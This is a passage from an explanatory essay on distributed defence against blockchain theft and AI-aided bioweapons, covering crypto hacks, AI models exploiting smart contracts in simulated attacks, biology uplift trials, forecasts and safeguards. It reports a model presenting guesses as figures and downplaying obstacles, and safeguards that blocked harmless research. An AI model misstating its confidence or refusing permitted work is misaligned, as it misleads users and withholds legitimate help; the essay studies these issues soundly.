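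Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, replaced mining with staking in 2022. Participants lock up coins as a deposit, and the software destroys part of the deposit of anyone who vouches for two conflicting versions of the ledger. To reverse payments the network has finalised, attackers would have to put at least a third of all the deposits at risk. Dowd proposed bonds for much the same purpose, and Ethereum's deposits let the software punish an offender whom nobody can identify.

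### Large chains and small ones

Nobody is known to have reversed payments on Bitcoin or Ethereum through a majority attack. Small chains have done much worse. James Lovejoy, then at MIT, monitored 23 mined currencies from 2019 and recorded around 40 cases in which a rival version of the chain replaced at least six blocks.

Ethereum Classic, a smaller relative of Ethereum, suffered three majority attacks in August 2020. According to the data firm Bitquery, the first attacker spent about $192,000 on rented computing power and reversed payments worth about $5.6 million. The attacker could rent that much power because Ethereum Classic used the same kind of machines as Ethereum, which had far more of them. An honest majority within a small community therefore isn't enough if an attacker can rent more computing power from outside. A town that relied on its residents' AI to outmatch a local gang's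 would have the same problem if the gang could rent a data centre.

Middle-sized chains aren't entirely safe either. In August and September 2025, a rival project called Qubic paid miners to join it and replaced short stretches (up to 18 blocks) of the ledger of Monero, a currency then worth several billion dollars. Researchers doubted that Qubic had a majority of Monero's mining power, and it isn't known to have stolen anything.

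The economist Eric Budish argued in 2018 that this kind of security can never become cheap, because miners' earnings must keep pace with what an attacker could gain. Bitcoin pays miners about 450 new coins a day, which at $60,000 a coin comes to nearly $10 billion a year. The protection lasts only as long as people keep paying for it, whereas a mathematical proof that a program has no memory errors costs its users nothing more once it is written.

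Victims occasionally fight back. On Bitcoin Gold, another small chain, Lovejoy saw the same payments reversed and restored several times in February 2020, probably because a victim had also rented computing power. Fewer attackers would try if they expected victims to respond this way, but a victim has to notice the attack in time and have the money ready to rent computing power.

### What thieves steal

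Most thieves exploit mistakes in smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move coins automatically) or steal the keys of a company that stores coins for other people. Few attack the ledger itself.

Several firms add up the losses. TRM Labs and Chainalysis trace stolen coins for clients, and Immunefi runs a marketplace for reporting flaws, so all three benefit from public concern about theft. Fortune (2023) put the 2022 total at nearly $4 billion, then a record. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reported Chainalysis's figure for 2025, and *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (Basis Desk, 2026) reported Immunefi's for 2026.

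| Period | Amount stolen | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $3.4 billion | Chainalysis |
| January to June 2025 | $2.3 billion in 83 hacks | TRM Labs |
| January to June 2026 | $972 million in 207 hacks | TRM Labs |
| January to November 2026 | $8.84 billion in 377 hacks | Immunefi |

The firms don't count the same things. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) puts 2025 losses at $2.51 billion, about a quarter less than Chainalysis does, so it is safest to compare years within a single firm's series.

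One theft accounts for most of the 2026 total. On 29 October, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. Without it, Immunefi's total would be about $2.5 billion. Binance's first investigation pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, and TRM Labs attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking unit, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026). In 2025, the same unit took $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit.

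TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High as Losses Fall* (2026) shows the same pattern in the first half of 2026, before the Binance theft. Flawed contracts accounted for 125 of the 207 hacks but only a small share of the money lost. Compromised keys and company systems accounted for about 15% of the hacks and 76% of the losses. The median hack cost about $219,000 and the average $4.7 million.

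So the worst losses happen where someone is in charge. Binance is an ordinary company that holds coins for its customers, many of whom would rather trust it than guard their own keys. Its losses are weak evidence against distribution, but they suggest that people given a system with no centre will often build central services for convenience, and that thieves will then target those services.

### Bounties, volunteers and friendly hackers

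No one has authority over a public blockchain, so people who want to stop thieves have developed their own methods. The simplest is a bug bounty, a reward for privately reporting a flaw. In 2022 Wormhole, which moves coins between blockchains, paid $10 million for a single report. Bounties are often about 10% of the money at risk, so people who find flaws can earn a fair amount by reporting them, without risking arrest.

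When a thief is exploiting a flaw in a program, a friendly hacker can use the same flaw to take the remaining coins first and return them to their owners. In July 2017 a thief took about 153,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, from accounts that used a faulty program by the company Parity. Volunteers called the White Hat Group then took about 377,000 ether from the other vulnerable accounts and gave it back.

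This works because robbing an account and rescuing it take the same skill. It is the best real example of Christiano's strategy-stealing, and it is an argument for wide access to hacking ability, since the volunteers needed to be as good as the thief. But wide access also let theft spread at Nomad, another service for moving coins, in August 2022. Once one person found a way to withdraw other people's money, hundreds copied him, and about $190 million was gone within hours. Some of them were rescuers, but Nomad got back less than a quarter of the money.

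Rescuers are now somewhat organised. The Security Alliance, or SEAL, runs a volunteer emergency line and has written an agreement that lets the owners of a contract authorise rescues in advance, because taking someone's coins to protect them without permission looks a lot like theft. The tracing firm Global Ledger found that the average time between a hack and its public disclosure fell from 37.2 hours in the first half of 2025 to 17.7 hours a year later. Faster disclosure helps people trace coins, but 17.7 hours is still much longer than the 20 minutes the Binance thieves needed.

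Victims also bargain with thieves. In 2023 a thief returned nearly all of the roughly $197 million he had taken from the lending program Euler, after its makers offered $1 million for information leading to his arrest. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that Chainflip, which swaps coins between blockchains, offered a thief 10% to return $12 million and threatened him with the police. He had already moved the money through a service that hides where coins come from. Chainflip's security was also distributed, and any transfer was supposed to need 100 of its 150 operators, but the thief signed with the system's own key.

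These methods have worked well against amateurs and opportunists. But the North Korean unit that has done by far the most damage has no reason to accept a 10% bounty.

### Where a centre came back

In 2016 the DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, raised about $150 million. That June someone exploited a flaw to move about a third of the money into an account where the fund's rules locked it for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the software that returned the coins to investors. In a hurried online vote, about 87% were in favour, though holders of only around 5% of all ether took part. Most miners and exchanges adopted the new version in July.

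Some people objected that a ledger which a majority can rewrite for a good cause is still under someone's control. They continued running the old version, in which the thief kept his coins, and it became Ethereum Classic. Nobody could force them to accept the reversal, which is more freedom than a central controller would have given them. But their smaller chain no longer had Ethereum's computing power to protect it, which left it open to the attacks of 2020. After someone accidentally locked up about $150 million in November 2017, Ethereum's users debated a similar rescue and decided against it.

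Since then, the companies that issue stablecoins have become a faster kind of authority. They promise to exchange these tokens for dollars, and they can usually freeze them in anyone's account. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze $971 million of the stolen coins 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. The analysis firm Elliptic later found that companies and other bodies had frozen about 44% of the total, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

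Part of the frozen money was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum has a Security Council with emergency powers, and the council moved about $30 million out of the thief's reach without his key. It could use the same powers to take anyone else's coins. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, notes that the recovery raised new questions about who controls the network.

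Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, and the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in the two currencies when TRM Labs published *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026). *The $6.3 billion Binance hack* (Roberts, 2026) cites evidence that they had moved quickly to get more, immediately using stolen coins as collateral for a loan in ether. Three weeks later, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, and the thieves had sent another $149 million in bitcoin to services that mix many people's coins together.

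The response to the largest theft on record worked mainly where a company or council could freeze the stolen coins. There were several of these bodies, and none could freeze the others' coins, so the arrangement is more like competing gatekeepers than a single controller.

The police have had some large successes as well. In 2022 American investigators seized about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. The public ledger let them follow the coins for years, but they needed a search warrant to get the keys and a court to send the thief to prison. Warrants and courts are not much use against people who work for the North Korean government.

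### AI agents and flawed contracts

Smart contracts are convenient for measuring AI hacking because a tester can copy a blockchain, let an AI attack the copy and see how much money it would have stolen. In a December 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models, given up to an hour per attempt, together exploited 207 of the contracts, for $550 million in simulated thefts.

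Models might have read about some of these attacks in training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 of these contracts, just over half, and took up to $4.6 million in simulation. The best models' simulated takings had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. However, two contracts made up 92% of the money, so the trend reflects those two contracts more than steady progress.

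The researchers then tested 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once over all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1,738 per flaw, and each flaw could be exploited for an average of $1,847. A thief would have made a profit of $109 per flaw, while an honest searcher paid a 10% bounty would have received about $185 per flaw and lost more than $1,500 on each.

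Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou had found the same imbalance earlier in 2025, in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*. They calculated that if one contract in a thousand has a flaw, a thief breaks even when the flaw is worth $6,000, but a bounty hunter breaks even only at $60,000. This is a serious problem for the idea that honest searchers will win by outnumbering thieves, because a thief using the same AI earns ten times as much.

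The owner of a contract is in a much better position than either, because he only has to check his own program. A single run of GPT-5 can miss a flaw, but at an average of $1.22 per run he could afford hundreds. But many owners don't check, and some have disappeared. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the makers of one flawed contract, and while the researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL, an anonymous friendly hacker saved the money. They found no way to contact the makers of the other, and a thief took about $1,000 four days after the AI found the flaw.

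The models in that study are now a year old. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published *EVMbench*, a test based on 120 flaws from professional reviews of contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 72% of the attack tasks, compared with 32% for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier. Models were worse at finding every flaw in a program or fixing one without breaking something else, perhaps because an attacker can stop at the first flaw that pays.

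Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. TRM Labs counted two and a half times as many hacks in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Most were small attacks on contracts, which is roughly the pattern cheap AI hacking would produce. But the firm attributes the rise to the growing number of contracts, and it has no count of hacks in which AI helped. For defenders, Immunefi credits AI with helping researchers find 37 critical flaws in November 2026. Better code analysis would not have prevented Binance's problem, which involved a laptop and access to its systems.

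### Losses that somebody can repay

Binance set aside $6.34 billion of its own money to cover the theft. Within a month it had lifted its freeze on withdrawals and said that customers' assets were fully backed (Cabral, 2026, *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*). Binance was rich enough to absorb a loss that would have ruined most companies. Reserves like this, along with insurance and refunds, let the whole system keep running after failures that its defences didn't stop. Money can't bring back people killed by a pathogen, so a record of surviving large thefts is weak evidence about how well such a system would cope with attacks on lives.

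Most of the people who lost money on blockchains had also chosen to take part. They could read the warnings, put in only what they could afford to lose, or stay away, as most of the world does. Someone who catches an engineered disease on a bus hasn't chosen to take that risk. Blockchain theft can also harm people who never accepted the risk. Experts believe, for example, that North Korea uses stolen coins to help pay for its nuclear weapons.

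## Biology: trials, expert forecasts and the hardest case for a balance

A pathogen can spread by itself, whereas the October 2026 theft from Binance, though huge, did not cause further thefts by itself. If each infected person infects two others five days later, one case leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round of infections, after 100 days. Investigators may also never find the pathogen's maker, since scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began after years of investigation. Vaccines also come late. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials and authorisation took until December.

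Critics therefore expect a distributed balance to fail in biology if it fails anywhere, and even Zuckerberg wants controls on physical materials there. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes policy analysts who think that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state, which other countries have to deter. The analysts propose nine layers of defence to cover both kinds of attacker.

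### Novices in a laboratory

How much danger AI adds depends first on uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with other available help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which had 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

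Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI users succeeded more often at keeping human cells alive (69% compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

With only nine successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

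AI helps novices more with biology tasks done on a computer than with lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. One explanation for the gap is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people get from practice and can't easily learn from text.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the trial's chat records and notebooks. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which takes no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 56 took a workable plan into the laboratory, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21%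 of all 56.

If 41% of all 60 people who requested materials had succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes on this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. But bad advice clearly caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by someone who worked on the trial, recommends running a new one every six months.

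The trial left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps into one project. But a real attacker would also have more than eight weeks. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Most of the novices failed even with a fully equipped laboratory, so inexperience is a real barrier, but practice can remove it.

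### From novices to experts

AI could still help experts despite a null result for novices. The novices often couldn't tell when a model was wrong or think of the right follow-up question. A trained biologist can discard the bad advice and use the rest. But experts may gain less, because they already know much of what a model would tell them.

Uplift for novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, whereas uplift for experts could make the worst attack more severe. A large effect in a trial of novices would be alarming mainly because there are so many novices.

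Most of the evidence on how much AI helps experts comes from written exercises run by the companies that sell the models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists writing virology protocols scored 0.64 out of 1 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet. A protocol that scores well on paper may still fail in a laboratory, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial testing whether AI helps experienced biologists.

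Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic treated the model as having reached only the lower threshold.

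The biologists who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 for that assessment gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model the top score, which is for insight comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The model made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and played down obstacles until users challenged it. People with the relevant expertise caught these errors more often, which supports Hong and colleagues' explanation of why novices gained so little.

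In a defensive exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams of general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. So AI may let a good general biologist do much of a specialist's work, which would help a vaccine team as well as a weapons team.

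These judgements rest on few people. MCNAIR, an outside group, pointed out that the assessment may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three rating the model's help with chemical weapons. In June, Anthropic had called its verdict on the earlier Mythos 5 much less clear than its verdicts on previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The November assessment of Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), again placed the model below the higher threshold. Graders thought that what teams wrote with the model in a 16-hour exercise would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, though no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

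The suspicious users Anthropic has described were not novices either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose work with Claude could support weapons development. Gounder (2026) counts five cases in *Anthropic report*. Anthropic's wording doesn't establish that any of them wanted a weapon, since the same research can serve defence. The company could notice and stop them only because it hosted the model.

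### What forecasters expect

Nobody can run a trial of pandemics, so the Forecasting Research Institute asks people to estimate the risk. In its July 2025 study, summarized in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The right-hand column below shows the total risk over 30 years if each yearly risk stayed the same.

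| Situation | Experts' median risk per year | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 9% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 36% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 31% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 11% |

The experts forecast that the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. These safeguards include requiring frontier models to have closed weights and resist jailbreaks, and legally requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts' most hopeful figure therefore assumes that a few gatekeepers control access to both AI and DNA, so it does not support a balance based on open weights.

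Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own estimates, the risk should then have been closer to 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people, including 30 with a strong forecasting record, about the risk in the same year, the median was again 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Perhaps people worry less about a test once AI has passed it and nothing terrible has happened.

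The panel also predicted the results of Hong's trial. Its median guess was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists overestimated the most. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI increased success from 5% to 25%.

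The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The forecasts also include accidents, and preventing those is a different task from stopping deliberate attacks. In 1977 an influenza strain that had been missing for two decades returned, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and killed perhaps 700,000 people. One such event in the 80 years since the Second World War would suggest a risk of over 1% a year even without AI, so 0.3% may be too low.

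In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether AI will benefit cyberattackers or defenders more. On biology, they stress that many of the same tools can help design both medicines and weapons. They report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices, but that only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

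### Defences anyone can set up

Physical defences don't have to be perfect. If each person passes the disease to two others, as in the example, a measure that prevents 30% of infections lowers that number to 1.4. The twentieth round then has about 840 new cases instead of a million. Two independent measures of this kind lower the number to 0.98, and the outbreak slowly dies out. Each building or household can add such protection on its own, as Buterin's programme intends.

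Clean air is the most promising of these measures because people have to do so little. An Italian study of more than 10,000 classrooms during the COVID-19 pandemic found that students in rooms with mechanical ventilation had at least a 74% lower risk of infection than students in rooms that relied on open windows. Ventilation was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the schools may explain part of this. A small randomised trial in Australian care homes found no clear overall benefit from air purifiers in residents' own rooms, perhaps because residents also met outside their rooms. Adoption is also slow. ASHRAE, a professional body for building engineers, published a standard for limiting airborne infection in 2023, but building owners can ignore it unless a local code adopts it.

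A well-fitting N95 mask filters out at least 95% of airborne particles, but only while someone wears it. In a large trial in Bangladesh, researchers gave out masks in about 300 villages and encouraged people to wear them. The share of people wearing them properly rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9% compared with similar villages. People might wear masks more readily in a deadlier outbreak, but they would need to have the masks already, because factories can't supply everyone in the first week.

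Local detection gives people a reason to put the masks on. American health agencies have tested sewage for the COVID-19 virus since 2020, but such tests usually look for germs chosen in advance and could miss a new one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal a new germ, but so far this happens mainly in pilot programmes. A town that finds something also has to persuade other towns to act.

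AI can speed up a vaccine much less than its skill at design suggests. Moderna spent only two days of the eleven months on design, and most of the time went on testing and manufacturing. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days, but that is still long enough for the millionfold growth in the example. Distribution adds further delay. At the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Widely distributed AI could let more people propose vaccines, but only a few organisations could test and make them.

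### Defences that need a chokepoint

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialised companies. Those companies can check what customers are ordering and whether they have a good reason. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium do this voluntarily and estimate that they have about 80% of the market. An attacker can look for a careless supplier among the rest, so screening works best if every supplier has to do it.

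Screening has often been poor in practice. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered pieces of a dangerous historical virus, harmless by themselves, from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI can make screening harder. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that suppliers' screening software missed many dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The team helped develop a patch before publishing, and the patched software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. So defenders can sometimes fix weaknesses at biology's chokepoints, even though they can't patch human bodies the way they patch software.

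Legal controls on DNA orders remain weak. In 2024 the United States told federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 called for that policy to be revised or replaced. In September 2026 Gounder, a physician, still pointed to gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research. Controls on existing stocks of pathogens are stricter. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous ones must register, and their staff must pass FBI checks. These rules make theft harder but don't stop someone from building a virus with ordered DNA.

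Developers of hosted models can refuse to help, but this also hinders some honest scientists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too much harmless work, but continued to block virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical researchers to apply for the less restricted version, so a small vaccine laboratory that wants access has to convince Anthropic that it really is a vaccine laboratory.

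Withholding dangerous training data is the only one of these chokepoints that can still work after a model's weights are released. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed texts on dangerous biology before training some fairly small models. The models were otherwise about as capable as models trained on unfiltered data, and retraining them on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material did not fully restore the knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information that a user included in a prompt, so an attacker with the right papers could get around the gap. The method also requires every developer of a capable open model to take part, because a single developer who doesn't can supply everyone with a model that has the knowledge.

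A chokepoint on the DNA supply, like the one Bostrom suggested, would leave people free to download any AI model. Regulators would need power over a few dozen suppliers, which is far less power than a central controller of AI would have. The protection would weaken if cheap machines let people make long stretches of DNA at home, unless manufacturers built screening into the machines.

### Rare so far

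Optimists such as Zuckerberg reply that attacks of this kind have been rare even though people have long been able to carry them out. A pandemic would also endanger most criminals' own families. If very few people want to kill on that scale, giving more people the ability may change little.

Biological attacks are rare partly because groups that want to carry them out lack the ability. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and an intention to kill many people. Its biological attacks failed, and it turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Better advice might have helped such a group, and a different group might not have given up on biological weapons.

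Nobody has deliberately started a pandemic in the 80 years since the Second World War. If the chance had been 3.7% a year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. All the yearly risks in the Forecasting Research Institute's table are below 3.7%, so we can't tell from this record which of them is right.

A better test is to look at people who already have the skills. Suppose that 10,000 biologists have been able to start a pandemic for 20 years and none has tried. By the same reasoning, the chance that one of them tries in a given year is probably below 1 in 67,000. If AI gave a million people the same ability, there could be up to 15 attempts a year at that rate. But the record would also be consistent with a chance of 1 in 10 million, which would mean one attempt a decade on average. The optimists may be right, but their evidence is about a small group with years of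 training, colleagues around them and careers to lose.

Scientific training doesn't guarantee good intentions, since the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government anthrax researcher. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates. It concludes that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. The size of the increase would depend mostly on how many of those graduates wanted to attack, which the historical record leaves very uncertain.

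### Mirror life

Air filters and vaccines at least protect against threats that resemble natural diseases. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which might not resemble them. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth consistently builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

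The group included researchers who had been working towards mirror cells. They thought building one would take at least a decade, but concluded that nobody should do it unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. They also asked funders not to pay for it. The group predicted the danger from what biologists know about immunity and ecology, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. Such a bacterium might find too little food to spread, for example, though the group thought some kinds could live on nutrients that have no mirror form.

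Some ordinary defences would still help against mirror life. Filters catch particles regardless of which way their molecules turn, and chemists could probably make mirror-image antibiotics. But nobody can filter the air over a forest or give antibiotics to every wild animal and field of wheat. Mirror life therefore comes closer than any natural disease to Bostrom's black ball, and to the kind of weapon the forum author describes, which good defences elsewhere can't make up for.

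For now, protection comes from laboratories' restraint, without a central controller. The few laboratories with the necessary skills know one another, depend on the same funders and would probably hear if a colleague started such a project. They resemble the small bands in which Boehm found people restraining bullies. This protection would be much weaker if AI made the work easy enough for thousands of laboratories, because any one that ignored the warning could release something that none of the others knew how to stop.
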